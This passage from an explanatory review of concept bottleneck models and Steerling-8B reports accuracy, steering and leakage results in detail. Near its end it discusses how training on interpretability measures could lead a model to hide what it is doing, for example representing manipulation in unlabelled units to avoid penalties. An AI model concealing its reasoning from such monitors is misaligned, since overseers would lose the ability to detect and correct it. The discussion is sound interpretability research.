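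A readable final layer also lets people edit the whole model, whereas Koh and colleagues corrected one prediction at a time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers on misleading data, such as keyboards that always appeared with a cat. They showed 30 machine learning practitioners the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and asked which to delete. The participants did not know what the misleading cue was and took about 34 seconds per model. Their deletions raised average accuracy on the affected class, in images without the cue, from 62.0% to 71.9%, while random deletions lowered it to 60.4%. Retraining on images without the cue raised accuracy to 82.4%, but the participants' edits required no new images. In a separate test, the researchers deleted the known cue themselves. Models with a bypass gained less from this, probably because the bypass still carried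 information about the cue.

### Doing without concept labels

Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the remaining manual work. They asked GPT-3 to list each class's most important features, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They deleted concepts that were too long, nearly repeated a class name or another concept, or seemed absent from the images. They then used CLIP to score how well each training image matched each remaining concept, and trained a linear layer on the frozen model's activations to reproduce these scores. They dropped any concept whose scores the layer could not reproduce well.

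On ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, this gave 4,505 concepts and an accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the original model. Part of the drop comes from allowing only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. An ordinary network with the same limit reached 74.4%, so the concepts account for about 2.4 percentage points of the drop. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also removes the dependence on CLIP and tests its method on 40 architectures.

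### High accuracy with meaningless concepts

As in the earlier experiment with random planes, high accuracy does not show that the concepts mean anything. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. The models still classified images from 100 ImageNet classes with more than 85% accuracy.

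The reason is that both new layers are linear. If W_c computes the concept scores and W_F computes the answer from them, the result is W_F W_c f(x), a single linear layer applied to the original activations. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates, a and b, and the answer depends only on a. Two arbitrary "concepts" might have the scores a + b and a − b. The final layer can add them and divide by two to recover a exactly, whatever the scores are called.

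Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU between two linear layers in the part that computes the concept scores, so the matrices no longer merge. Accuracy then fell by about 25 points when the concepts were irrelevant. This makes accuracy more informative about the concept list, but it doesn't rule out leakage. They say their best models still need testing for it.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, checked directly whether the scores match their labels. They used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which the true concepts are known. For each model they trained a final layer as usual, then replaced it with a fixed rule that is always right if the concept scores are right:

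| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Species of object right, trained layer | Species of object right, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, abstract patterns instead of objects | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

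Guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The trained layer learned to use whatever information the faulty scores contained, which hid every failure. The 85% in the last row is also misleading. Each object has only one shape, colour and texture, so a detector that nearly always outputs "no" is right about most concepts.

Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancel out over many images. But if a labelling model makes a consistent error, such as reporting a boat whenever it detects water, the "boat" unit learns to respond to water. These labelling models probably make fewer errors on photographs than on coloured shapes on a white background, because photographs are closer to their training data, but any consistent errors would have the same effect.

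### Fine-tuning a language model through concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to a pretrained language model and also changed the model itself. For text classification, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A second model, which turns texts into vectors, scored how similar each training text was to each concept. The researchers set the score to zero when the text and the concept belonged to different classes. They fine-tuned the language model and the concept layer to reproduce these scores, then trained a sparse final layer on top.

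With the small language model RoBERTa, accuracy on four datasets was within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly higher on two of them. Without the step that sets scores to zero, accuracy was one to five points lower. That step adds information about the correct class to the concept labels. For example, a negative review that praises the lobster gets a zero for "amazing flavors" because ChatGPT listed that concept under positive reviews. The layer therefore learns to predict the class as well as the concepts, a form of leakage, so the high accuracy does not show that the concepts are sufficient.

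On average, people rated how well units matched their labels at 4.12 out of 5. An earlier design, which Sun and colleagues rebuilt with far fewer labelled texts, scored 2.75. Switching off the "overpriced" unit changed the prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. Another model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about the price. That model may have misclassified the rest, or the unit may have encoded more than overpricing.

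A short list of concepts holds far too little information for writing text, so Sun and colleagues added to Llama 3 8B both units for a few concepts, such as four news topics, and a side channel of unnamed units to carry the rest. The final layer could ignore the concept units if the unnamed units also carried the concepts. To prevent this, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier fail.

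They tested steering by setting one concept unit to 100 and the others to zero, and checking whether the resulting text was about that concept. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability:

| Dataset (number of concepts) | Steering success | Success without the adversarial classifier | Perplexity | Perplexity after ordinary fine-tuning |
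|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews (2) | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News (4) | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries (14) | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The adversarial training clearly improved control. Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity small because broken text can score around 500, but perplexity nearly doubled on Yelp reviews. The main comparison also omits prompting, which steered best in AxBench. In a chatbot with four concept units, one unit detected harmful requests and another made the answers harmless. The steering worked 91% of the time. However, a third unit made the answers toxic, so whoever controls the units can also use them to cause harm.

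### Pruning and extending a feature dictionary

A sparse autoencoder provides many features, but it may lack one for the concept a user wants. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) studied a 65,536-feature autoencoder trained on the activations of CLIP's image encoder. They labelled each feature with the concept whose CLIP scores best matched its activations, and scored the feature's interpretability by how close the match was.

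Kulkarni and colleagues measured steering with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and uses the same encoder. They gave it a blank white image, raised one feature and asked for a one-word description. A feature scored well if the answer was close in meaning to its label. Only 19% of the features were above average on both measures, and 36% were below average on both. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and the useful share rose to 29% when they used the steering score of the encoder's ordinary neurons as the threshold. The dictionary covered 96% of a list of 1,197 simple visual concepts, but only 73% and 55% of two longer lists related to ImageNet, even though the SAE had been trained on ImageNet images.

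Their remedy keeps the 30,000 features with the best combined scores and adds about 2,200 units for wanted concepts that the dictionary lacks. The image encoder and the old features stay frozen. Training adjusts only the new units, with three aims:

- The whole dictionary should reconstruct the activations well.
- Each new unit should match CLIP's score for its concept.
- The same score should be readable from the reconstructed activation, so that changing the unit changes the concept.

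| Units | Interpretability (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Discarded features | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept features | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| New dictionary | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32% in interpretability and 14.5% in steering across three systems. At least in LLaVA, the kept features alone score about as well as the new dictionary, so nearly all of the gain on these measures comes from deleting weak features. The researchers also chose the kept features using the same kinds of score that they report. The added units help mainly by covering missing concepts, and they score better than the average original feature on both measures. Reconstruction was only slightly worse. CLIP classified ImageNet images with 73.8% accuracy from the new dictionary's output, compared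 with 74.1% from the old one's.

*AlignSAE* (2025), a similar design for language models, reserves one unit for each concept on a list, such as a person's city of birth, and leaves the other units free. It trains the reserved units to be uncorrelated with the free ones instead of deleting features.

### Does the layer describe the model or replace it?

In a post-hoc bottleneck without a bypass, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept score contributed to the answer. But this calculation explains only the new model. Rudin's objection about COMPAS still applies if the calculation is used to explain the original model.

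Suppose a skin classifier has learned to rely on the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious lesions. A developer freezes it and adds a layer of eight medical concepts, followed by a new final layer. The new final layer could produce the right diagnosis from information in the activations other than the rulers, and its weights would look medically sensible. Someone who used those weights to explain the original classifier would not learn about the rulers. To find out whether the original model used a concept, the developer would have to remove that concept's direction from the activations, put the original last layer back and see whether the answer changes.

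Fine-tuning replaces more of the original model. Sun and colleagues changed the language model's own weights, so their concept units do not describe what the pretrained model did. Gao and colleagues therefore class this design as intrinsic, although the explanation corresponds less directly to the computation because the units are unnamed.

The extended dictionary is closer to a description, because the encoder and LLaVA are unchanged. If raising an added unit changes LLaVA's answer in the expected way, LLaVA's existing layers must already respond to that direction. But the test used a blank image and a very high activation, so it doesn't show how much the direction matters for ordinary pictures. The added units may also represent information that their labels don't cover. In the original dictionary, removing a feature that scored poorly on both measures damaged the reconstruction about four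 times as much as removing one that scored well on both. The new units have to make up for many such features, and training rewards them for doing so.

Replacing the original model is fine for a hospital that wants a classifier it can inspect and edit, provided it uses the new model and checks that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. But it is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know why the original model misbehaved.

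### Working with someone else's model

A university group or a small company can afford these methods. Oikarinen and colleagues built each of their models on one older graphics processor in at most 20 hours, or about $40 at $2 an hour. Kulkarni and colleagues also used a single processor, and fine-tuning Llama 3 8B took about as long with concept units as without them. On the bird photographs, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that an ordinary bottleneck needed about 20 times as many concept annotations as their method to perform similarly.

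A concept layer added to a frozen model can only use distinctions that the model's activations already contain. If the activations do not distinguish a blue-whitish veil from a reflection, the layer cannot either. Fine-tuning can teach the model the difference, but only with suitable labels.

Developers should spend some of the money saved on training on checking the concepts. They can label a few hundred images from the actual task and test each concept's score against those labels, then repeat the procedure with random concepts to see how much accuracy the real ones add. Schmalwasser and colleagues also offer a warning sign that requires no concept labels from the task, which is how easily a simple classifier can tell the images used to learn the concepts from the task's images. In their artificial data, the more easily the classifier did this, the more errors the concept scores contained,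 with a correlation above 0.9.

All these methods require access to the model's activations, and fine-tuning also requires its weights. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's model and read the replies cannot use any of these methods.

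## A language model trained with a concept layer from the start

Guide Labs, the company Julius Adebayo runs, trained a language model from scratch with a concept layer built in. It released the model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published a full account in August. Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Earlier models with built-in concepts were much smaller and had far fewer concepts.

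Most language models write one token after another. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the one it can predict with the most confidence. It is trained to predict tokens that have been randomly blanked out of text. Guide Labs chose this design partly because the model learns what a missing token looks like, which helps researchers measure how much a word in the prompt mattered. The concept layer also works in ordinary language models.

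### From 44 million chunks to 33,732 labels

Training a concept layer requires labelled text, and nobody had a list of concepts broad enough for the web, science, mathematics and computer code. Guide Labs built one from the text itself with a system called Atlas. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, then tagged each chunk with its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. A passage about the video game Pokémon got tags such as "gaming", "informational-guide" and "neutral".

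This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. Atlas grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. It dropped about 17,000 clusters that Mistral Small rated as incoherent, had the same model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, leaving about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 relevant to alignment, bringing the total to 33,732. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%.

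Guide Labs trained a small annotator model on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks, then used it to label the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks. Mistral Small rated a sample of the annotator's labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the concept is weakly present and 3 means it is moderately present. People who checked samples from earlier stages gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than the model did. Even so, many of the labels probably name something the text only mentions briefly.

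### Do people recognise the concepts?

Because a language model named the concepts, the names could sound sensible without matching anything a person would recognise. Guide Labs tested this by showing nine annotators the words that are unusually common in a concept's chunks, ranked by their lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "lease" makes up one in 500 words in chunks about tenancy law but one in 50,000 words overall, its lift is 100. The annotators saw word lists for 100 concepts, without the names Atlas had given the concepts. They named each list and rated how clearly its words formed a single concept. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 55% of the ratings, and a 1 or 2 in 17%.

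Eight annotators then rated how well several names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

A name from Atlas had a 62% chance of outscoring one written by a person. The advantage was larger for lists that people had found coherent, which suggests that the language model was describing real patterns and not just writing plausible phrases. But the study covered only 34 concepts, a tiny part of the full list, and it tested names against words. It did not test whether the unit called "tenancy law" inside Steerling-8B responds to tenancy law.

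### Splitting the last vector

An ordinary transformer computes its token scores directly from the final vector h at each position. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The part k̂ comes from the known concepts, which have labels. Each known concept i has a learned embedding vector K_i, and a small network estimates the probability k_i that the concept is present. k̂ is the sum of k_i K_i over the known concepts. The model builds û in the same way from 101,196 unknown concepts, which have embeddings but no labels. The last part, ε, is the unexplained remainder. In the finished model, the sums at each position include only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones.

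The output matrix has a row W_y for each token y, and the token's score is the product of that row with h. The score therefore splits in the same way:

score of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose h is (2, 1, 2), and the model is choosing between "lease", with the row (1, 0, 1), and "recipe", with the row (−1, 1, 1):

| Part of h | Vector | Added to "lease" | Added to "recipe" |
|---|---|---|---|
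| tenancy law, 0.9 × (2, 0, 1) | (1.8, 0, 0.9) | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| formal tone, 0.4 × (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.4, 0) | 0 | 0.4 |
| an unknown concept, 0.5 × (0, 1, 2) | (0, 0.5, 1) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| unexplained remainder | (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | (2, 1, 2) | 4.0 | 1.0 |

"Lease" scores 3 points higher than "recipe", which makes it about 20 times as likely. The tenancy concept adds 3.6 points to that lead, and the other parts together reduce it by 0.6.

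This calculation is exact because ε is defined as whatever is left over, so it would be exact even if the concept vectors were random. A sparse autoencoder trained on the last layer of an ordinary model also gives an exact sum once its remainder is included. The split is useful only if the remainder is small and the concepts match their names, and both depend on training.

### Four losses

Training minimizes the sum of four losses, with equal weights:

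| Loss | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | Wrong predictions of the blanked-out tokens |
| Concept | Differences between the predicted concepts and the annotator's labels |
| Reconstruction | The squared distance between û and h − k̂_true, where k̂_true is k̂ computed from the labels |
| Independence | Correlation between k̂ and û |

The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole chunk, although the model predicts concepts token by token. It therefore computes the probability that the concept appears at least once among the blanked-out tokens:

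P = 1 − (1 − k_1)(1 − k_2)(1 − k_3) …

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, then P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.84. One high-probability token is enough to make P high, so the model can learn on its own where in the chunk the concept occurs. However, this loss treats every missing label as proof that the concept is absent, even though the annotator learned only from examples of concepts that were present. If the annotator misses a concept, training penalizes the model for detecting it.

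The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent everything the labels don't cover, and the independence loss penalizes them for duplicating the known concepts. Both losses adjust only the part of the network that computes the unknown concepts. The concept loss and the language modelling loss train the rest of the model.

### Feeding in the true labels

These losses allow leakage because the language modelling loss rewards any extra information the concept scores carry, as in the cats and dogs example. To limit this, Guide Labs often replaces the model's predicted probabilities with the labels before computing the output, a technique called teacher forcing. A label is either 0 or 1 and comes from outside the model, so the model cannot encode extra information in its exact value.

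Koh and colleagues' independent bottleneck used true labels throughout training. Guide Labs couldn't do that, because a language model has no labels when it is in use, so it must learn during training to work from its own predictions. For the first 15% of pretraining, the labels always replace the predictions. The share of predictions replaced then falls to half by the midpoint and stays there for the rest of pretraining. It falls to zero during mid-training, a shorter run of 150 billion tokens that follows. The unknown concepts have no labels, so their schedule uses h − k̂_true instead.

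Madsen and colleagues tested this schedule on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They took the tokens that each concept's embedding raises most and had Mistral Small rate how well they matched the concept's name. The score reached about 3.7 out of 5 when the share of true labels stayed at or above half, but stalled near 2.6 when the share fell to zero early on. Both versions did equally well on ordinary language tests, so a developer using only those tests would not have noticed that the names had stopped fitting.

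The full model's alignment score was 3.73 after pretraining and 3.77 after mid-training, although the labels had been phased out by then. This suggests that true labels matter most while the concepts are forming. But the score measures the embeddings, and leakage happens in the probabilities that multiply them. Madsen and colleagues report no direct measure of leakage.

### Steering with the model's own directions

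To steer an ordinary model, a researcher first has to find a direction for the concept. Steerling-8B already has one, the concept's embedding K_c. Guide Labs scales it to length 1, calls the result e_c, and adds it to the running vector at every blank position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

h ← h + γ e_c

The strength γ differs between concepts because the same strength changes token scores much more for some concepts than for others. Guide Labs sets γ so that the concept's largest direct effect on any token's score equals a fixed target. If the target is 4, a direction that raises any token's score by at most 2 at a strength of 1 gets a strength of 2, and one that raises it by at most 0.5 gets a strength of 8.

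Suppressing a concept takes more care, because subtracting its direction raises every token that points the opposite way. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the direction of a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Their method still pushes the vector away from the concept, but at the output it lowers only the tokens the concept would have raised. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes suppression as a repair, after a list of contributing concepts has shown what drove a harmful answer.

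For the main test, Madsen and colleagues sampled 72 concepts and had Mistral Small rate each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for fluency:

| Model and method | Concept | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
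| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse text. Even after mid-training, steering's combined score was slightly below prompting's score with the earlier model. Madsen and colleagues give no prompting result for the mid-trained model. Prompting was also a weak baseline, because the prompt only placed the concept's name and description before the text, and the model had not yet learned to follow instructions.

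The harmonic means in the table combine the two averages, which overstates the quality of the texts. If half the texts were fluent but off topic and the other half were on topic but unreadable, both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, even though no text was both fluent and on topic. Computed text by text, the score after mid-training is 0.963. This score isn't comparable with the AxBench results, which also include a rating for following the instruction.

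An earlier, larger test had similar results. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steered a model toward each of 100 concepts, using 20 prompts per concept. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the texts kept 84% of their original quality. The test had no prompting baseline.

The most informative result is that about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength when Madsen and colleagues injected them after pretraining. These mostly rarer concepts each had a name and an embedding that the model used in its predictions, but training had not included injected concepts, so the model had no way to respond to them.

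Guide Labs fixed much of this by training the model to be steered, since a built-in concept does not automatically work as a control. During mid-training, it injected concepts into about 400 million tokens of text, with a label on each token, and repeated this four times. It added one loss to train the model to recognise the injected concept and another to make the concept's high-lift words more likely. In a smaller trial, this raised the fluency of steered text from 0.989 to 1.139 and barely affected the other benchmarks.

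### Tracing an output to the prompt and the training data

Researchers can also trace an output of Steerling-8B to the words of the prompt that influenced it. The method, integrated gradients, moves a prompt token's vector in small steps from a blank's vector to the actual word's, and adds up the effect on the output's score at each step. Blanks appeared throughout Steerling-8B's training, so the method starts from an input the model has learned to process. In an ordinary model, researchers have to start from something like a vector of zeros, which never appeared in training.

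The link to training data is looser. The system searches for training chunks similar to a passage of output, but Madsen and colleagues state that similarity is not evidence of influence. They also want the similarity to reflect the model's own representations, but the searchable index holds vectors from the separate model that labelled the corpus, so a small extra network translates between the two. The search is therefore a good way to find related documents but provides only weak evidence about where the model learned something.

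### What the concept layer costs

The concept module makes up about 4% of the model's parameters. Most of it is two tables, one for detecting the known concepts and one for their embeddings. Each has 33,732 rows of 4,096 numbers, for a total of 276 million numbers. The module's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow, provided the list of known concepts stays the same length. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts eventually. At this model's width, a million would need about 8 billion numbers, roughly doubling the model's size, unless the tables could be compressed as the unknown concepts' embeddings already are.

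To see whether the layer makes models worse, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary language models and diffusion models of many sizes, with and without it. They fitted the best loss at each level of compute C to a power law, loss = a × C^α, where a more negative α means that extra compute helps more:

| Model | Exponent α (90% interval) | Fall in loss for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 12.9% |
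| Ordinary with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 11.5% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 15.3% |

Madsen and colleagues describe the difference as a small, fixed offset and conclude that the performance penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale. The intervals don't overlap, so the offset is real. Taken literally, it surprisingly means that models with concepts gain more from extra compute and would eventually overtake the others. Madsen and colleagues don't claim this. They think the smallest models with concepts are at a disadvantage because the concept list is far too large for them. In a model whose transformer has 10 million parameters, the concept module makes up 89% of all parameters. This disadvantage shrinks as models grow, which makes the curve look steeper than it should.

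That explanation is plausible, but it also means the exponents are of little use for estimating how much concepts would hurt a large model's performance. Another fit estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. For diffusion models, the 90% interval for this estimate runs from 1.95 to 2.84 without concepts and from 0.14 to 2.47 with them. These intervals are too wide to show whether concepts change the remaining loss.

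The compute budgets behind these fits also range only from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although Madsen and colleagues speak of three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, while the better of two extrapolations predicted 2.61.

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They trained three sizes of each kind of model on the same data, with and without concepts. Average scores on five benchmarks were nearly the same with and without concepts throughout training, especially for the larger models. This is good evidence that adding concepts reduces performance only slightly at those sizes. Guide Labs has not reported the obvious next test, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on Steerling's data without the concept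 layer.

Instead, Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with models from other developers, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute:

| Model | Average of 7 benchmarks, before instruction training | Average of 6 benchmarks, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
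| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B is about 11% below the average of the six other models, which fits the claim of "approximately 10%". It beats the two weakest, but would fall behind both without GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. After instruction training, the gap widens to about 26%. None of the competing models is recent by late-2026 standards.

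The models also differ in data, compute and design, so the gap can't be attributed to interpretability alone. Guide Labs also made some mistakes unrelated to concepts. During pretraining it gradually raised the share of blanked-out tokens to about 80%, which left the model little text to work from, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training with fewer blanks and more mathematics and code raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%. Pretraining took about 161,000 processor-hours, or about $320,000 at $2 an hour, not counting the labelling.

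### How much passes through named concepts

Guide Labs' main evidence that the model uses its concepts is a measure called concept contribution. For each predicted token, it compares the size of the three parts of the score:

contribution = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The average for Steerling-8B after mid-training is 0.876. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) gave an earlier figure of "over 84%". Both figures include the unknown concepts. In the "lease" example, the contribution is (2.7 + 1.0) / 4.0, or 0.925, of which the named concepts account for only 0.675.

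Madsen and colleagues do not report the named share for Steerling-8B, although they could calculate it from the same numbers. It could in principle be anything from almost zero to 0.876, but it is probably well below 0.876. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent everything the labels don't cover, and most labels are topics, which help little in predicting words like "of" or a closing bracket. In a small experiment, simplifying only the unknown concepts' embeddings lowered the contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, so the unknown concepts accounted for a noticeable part of it in that model.

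The formula also ignores signs. If the known concepts add 5 points to a token's score, the unknown concepts subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the concepts' contribution is 10/11, or 0.91, even though the remainder supplies the entire final score. The independence loss discourages such systematic cancelling but does not rule it out.

Some of the unknown concepts have recognizable meanings. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes ones for British spelling, typing errors, numbers written as words, and "you" in six languages. To interpret an unknown concept, researchers read the tokens that its embedding raises most, much as others read the output vectors of neurons. On a combined measure of coherence, the unknown concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known ones, though the two groups overlapped a good deal.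 Steerling-8B therefore still has to be searched after training. It has about three times as many unknown concepts as known ones, though they are probably easier to search than ordinary activations. Another training run could also produce a different set of unknown concepts, since only the list of known concepts stays the same between runs.

The remainder is important despite its small share. The design that Ismail and colleagues described sent only k̂ + û to the output, so every prediction had to pass through one of the two kinds of concept. Madsen and colleagues later found that this made a small model's predictions clearly worse, with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, falling from about 0.36 to 0.31. They therefore kept the remainder. But the three parts always add up to the original h. Unless someone edits a concept, the finished model writes exactly what it would write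 if h bypassed the concept module.

Only training therefore pushes the model to use concepts, by randomly dropping part of the remainder at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% afterwards. This seems to have had some effect, since Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder from the finished model makes little difference on several benchmarks. A more informative test would also remove the unknown concepts and measure what the model can still do with the named ones.

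The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent. If a chunk has ten labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0027. The model's readings on held-out text are better evidence. A passage with a given label gets a higher reading than one without it 96.2% of the time, though the labels come from the annotator and not from people.

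Madsen and colleagues also report that all four of their interpretability measures improve with compute. Concept contribution at eight billion parameters was 0.876, lower than the 0.915 predicted from the small models. The larger model's alignment score was 3.77, barely above the 3.7 that the model with 1.5 billion parameters reached on a small fraction of the data. Interpretability did not get worse with size, but the gains at the largest scale are modest.

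### What the explanation leaves out

The exact calculation covers only the last step, from the final vector to the scores. Before that, the text passes through 32 transformer layers that work like those of any other model. If Steerling-8B advises a tenant to sue, the calculation can show that "tenancy law" made the word "court" more likely, but not how the model got from the facts of the case to that advice. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their kind of interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, not a claim about every neuron or attention head.

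Another limit is that Guide Labs fixed the list of named concepts before training. Someone who later needs a concept that isn't on the list has to look among the unknown concepts, train a probe, or relabel the corpus and train again. Madsen and colleagues hope that future lists can grow. The current list also describes what documents are about. A label for text about fraud applies to news stories, court rulings and crime novels, and a model could recognise all of these without representing its own answer as deceptive. Even a long list drawn from the topics of web pages may therefore lack the concepts that matter most to someone worried about a model's intentions.

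### The objection to training on an interpretability measure

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised a more basic objection. It described the model as a diffusion model with something like a sparse autoencoder before the output, plus a loss that makes the autoencoder's activations match labels. Critics call this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique". If developers train a model to produce good results on the tool they use to inspect it, the model may learn to produce those results without becoming easier to understand. Steerling-8B might activate the right concepts while computing its answers some other way.

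Madsen and colleagues published their paper after this post and don't reply to it by name, but they set out five conditions that amount to a reply. A model counts as inherently interpretable only if its training produces all five:

| Condition | Requirement | Evidence for Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept is part of the computation that produces the output | True of the last step |
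| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention, to within a stated tolerance | Exact for edits at the last step |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the intervention | Blanks throughout, injected concepts only in mid-training |
| Interpretation | The name describes what the unit encodes | The human study and the alignment score |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction | 0.876, including unknown concepts |

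The conditions about cause and effect answer part of the objection. If someone lowers the tenancy concept from 0.9 to 0 and leaves the other parts alone, the score of "lease" falls by exactly 2.7, whereas using a probe doesn't guarantee such an effect. The other parts must stay fixed because recalculating the remainder would cancel the effect of the edit and leave the output unchanged. Templeton and colleagues also kept the remainder fixed when they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so in this respect a built-in concept has the same kind of causal effect as one found by searching.

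The guarantee also doesn't cover Guide Labs' steering method, which adds the concept in earlier layers. Later layers can then transform it in ways the simple sum doesn't predict. Madsen and colleagues show that such steering usually works, but they don't report how closely the explanation predicts the size of its effects, which their own agreement condition requires.

The reply is weaker on whether the names are right. Three of the four measures are training losses or closely related to them, so good scores mainly show that the model learned what it was trained to do. Madsen and colleagues point out that the alignment score was not a training target. That was true during pretraining, so the score of 3.73 at that stage is their best evidence against the objection. It is less true of mid-training, which rewarded injected concepts for making their own typical words more likely. But the score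 hardly changed afterwards, so there is no sign that mid-training inflated it.

The judging is also not very independent, because Mistral Small tagged the original text, named the concepts, and rated the labels, the alignment and the steering. If it gets a concept wrong, it may repeat the error at every stage. The main outside check is the study with human annotators, which did not involve the trained model.

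Still, the objection is weaker here than in the case it was made for. The danger is greatest when training penalizes a model for showing something, such as a sign of deception, because hiding it then avoids the penalty. Guide Labs rewards the model for correctly reporting what a text is about, so concealing that a passage concerns tenancy law brings no reward. The worst likely outcome is that the topic labels are accurate but contribute little to the answers. Publishing how much of the contribution comes from named concepts would largely settle whether that has happened.

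That could change with the next step Madsen and colleagues suggest, rewards that depend on which concepts a model uses to reach a decision. If training penalized the model whenever a concept for manipulation was active, the model could stop manipulating, or it could represent manipulation through unknown concepts and the remainder, where no label would reveal it. The independence loss would not reliably prevent this, because it penalizes only overlap with the known concepts, and a known concept that is never active overlaps with nothing.

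## Training for sparse internals without naming concepts

Guide Labs needed a list of 33,732 concepts before it could train Steerling-8B, and any concepts missing from the list ended up in unnamed units. Other developers use no list and instead change the architecture or the training so that each unit is more likely to have one clear meaning, then work out the meanings afterwards. They aim for readable units, whereas Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 got more readable neurons as a side effect of ordinary engineering.

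Most of the designs rely on sparse activations, where only a few units are active on any given input, or sparse weights, where each unit connects to only a few others.

### SoLU and the features it hid

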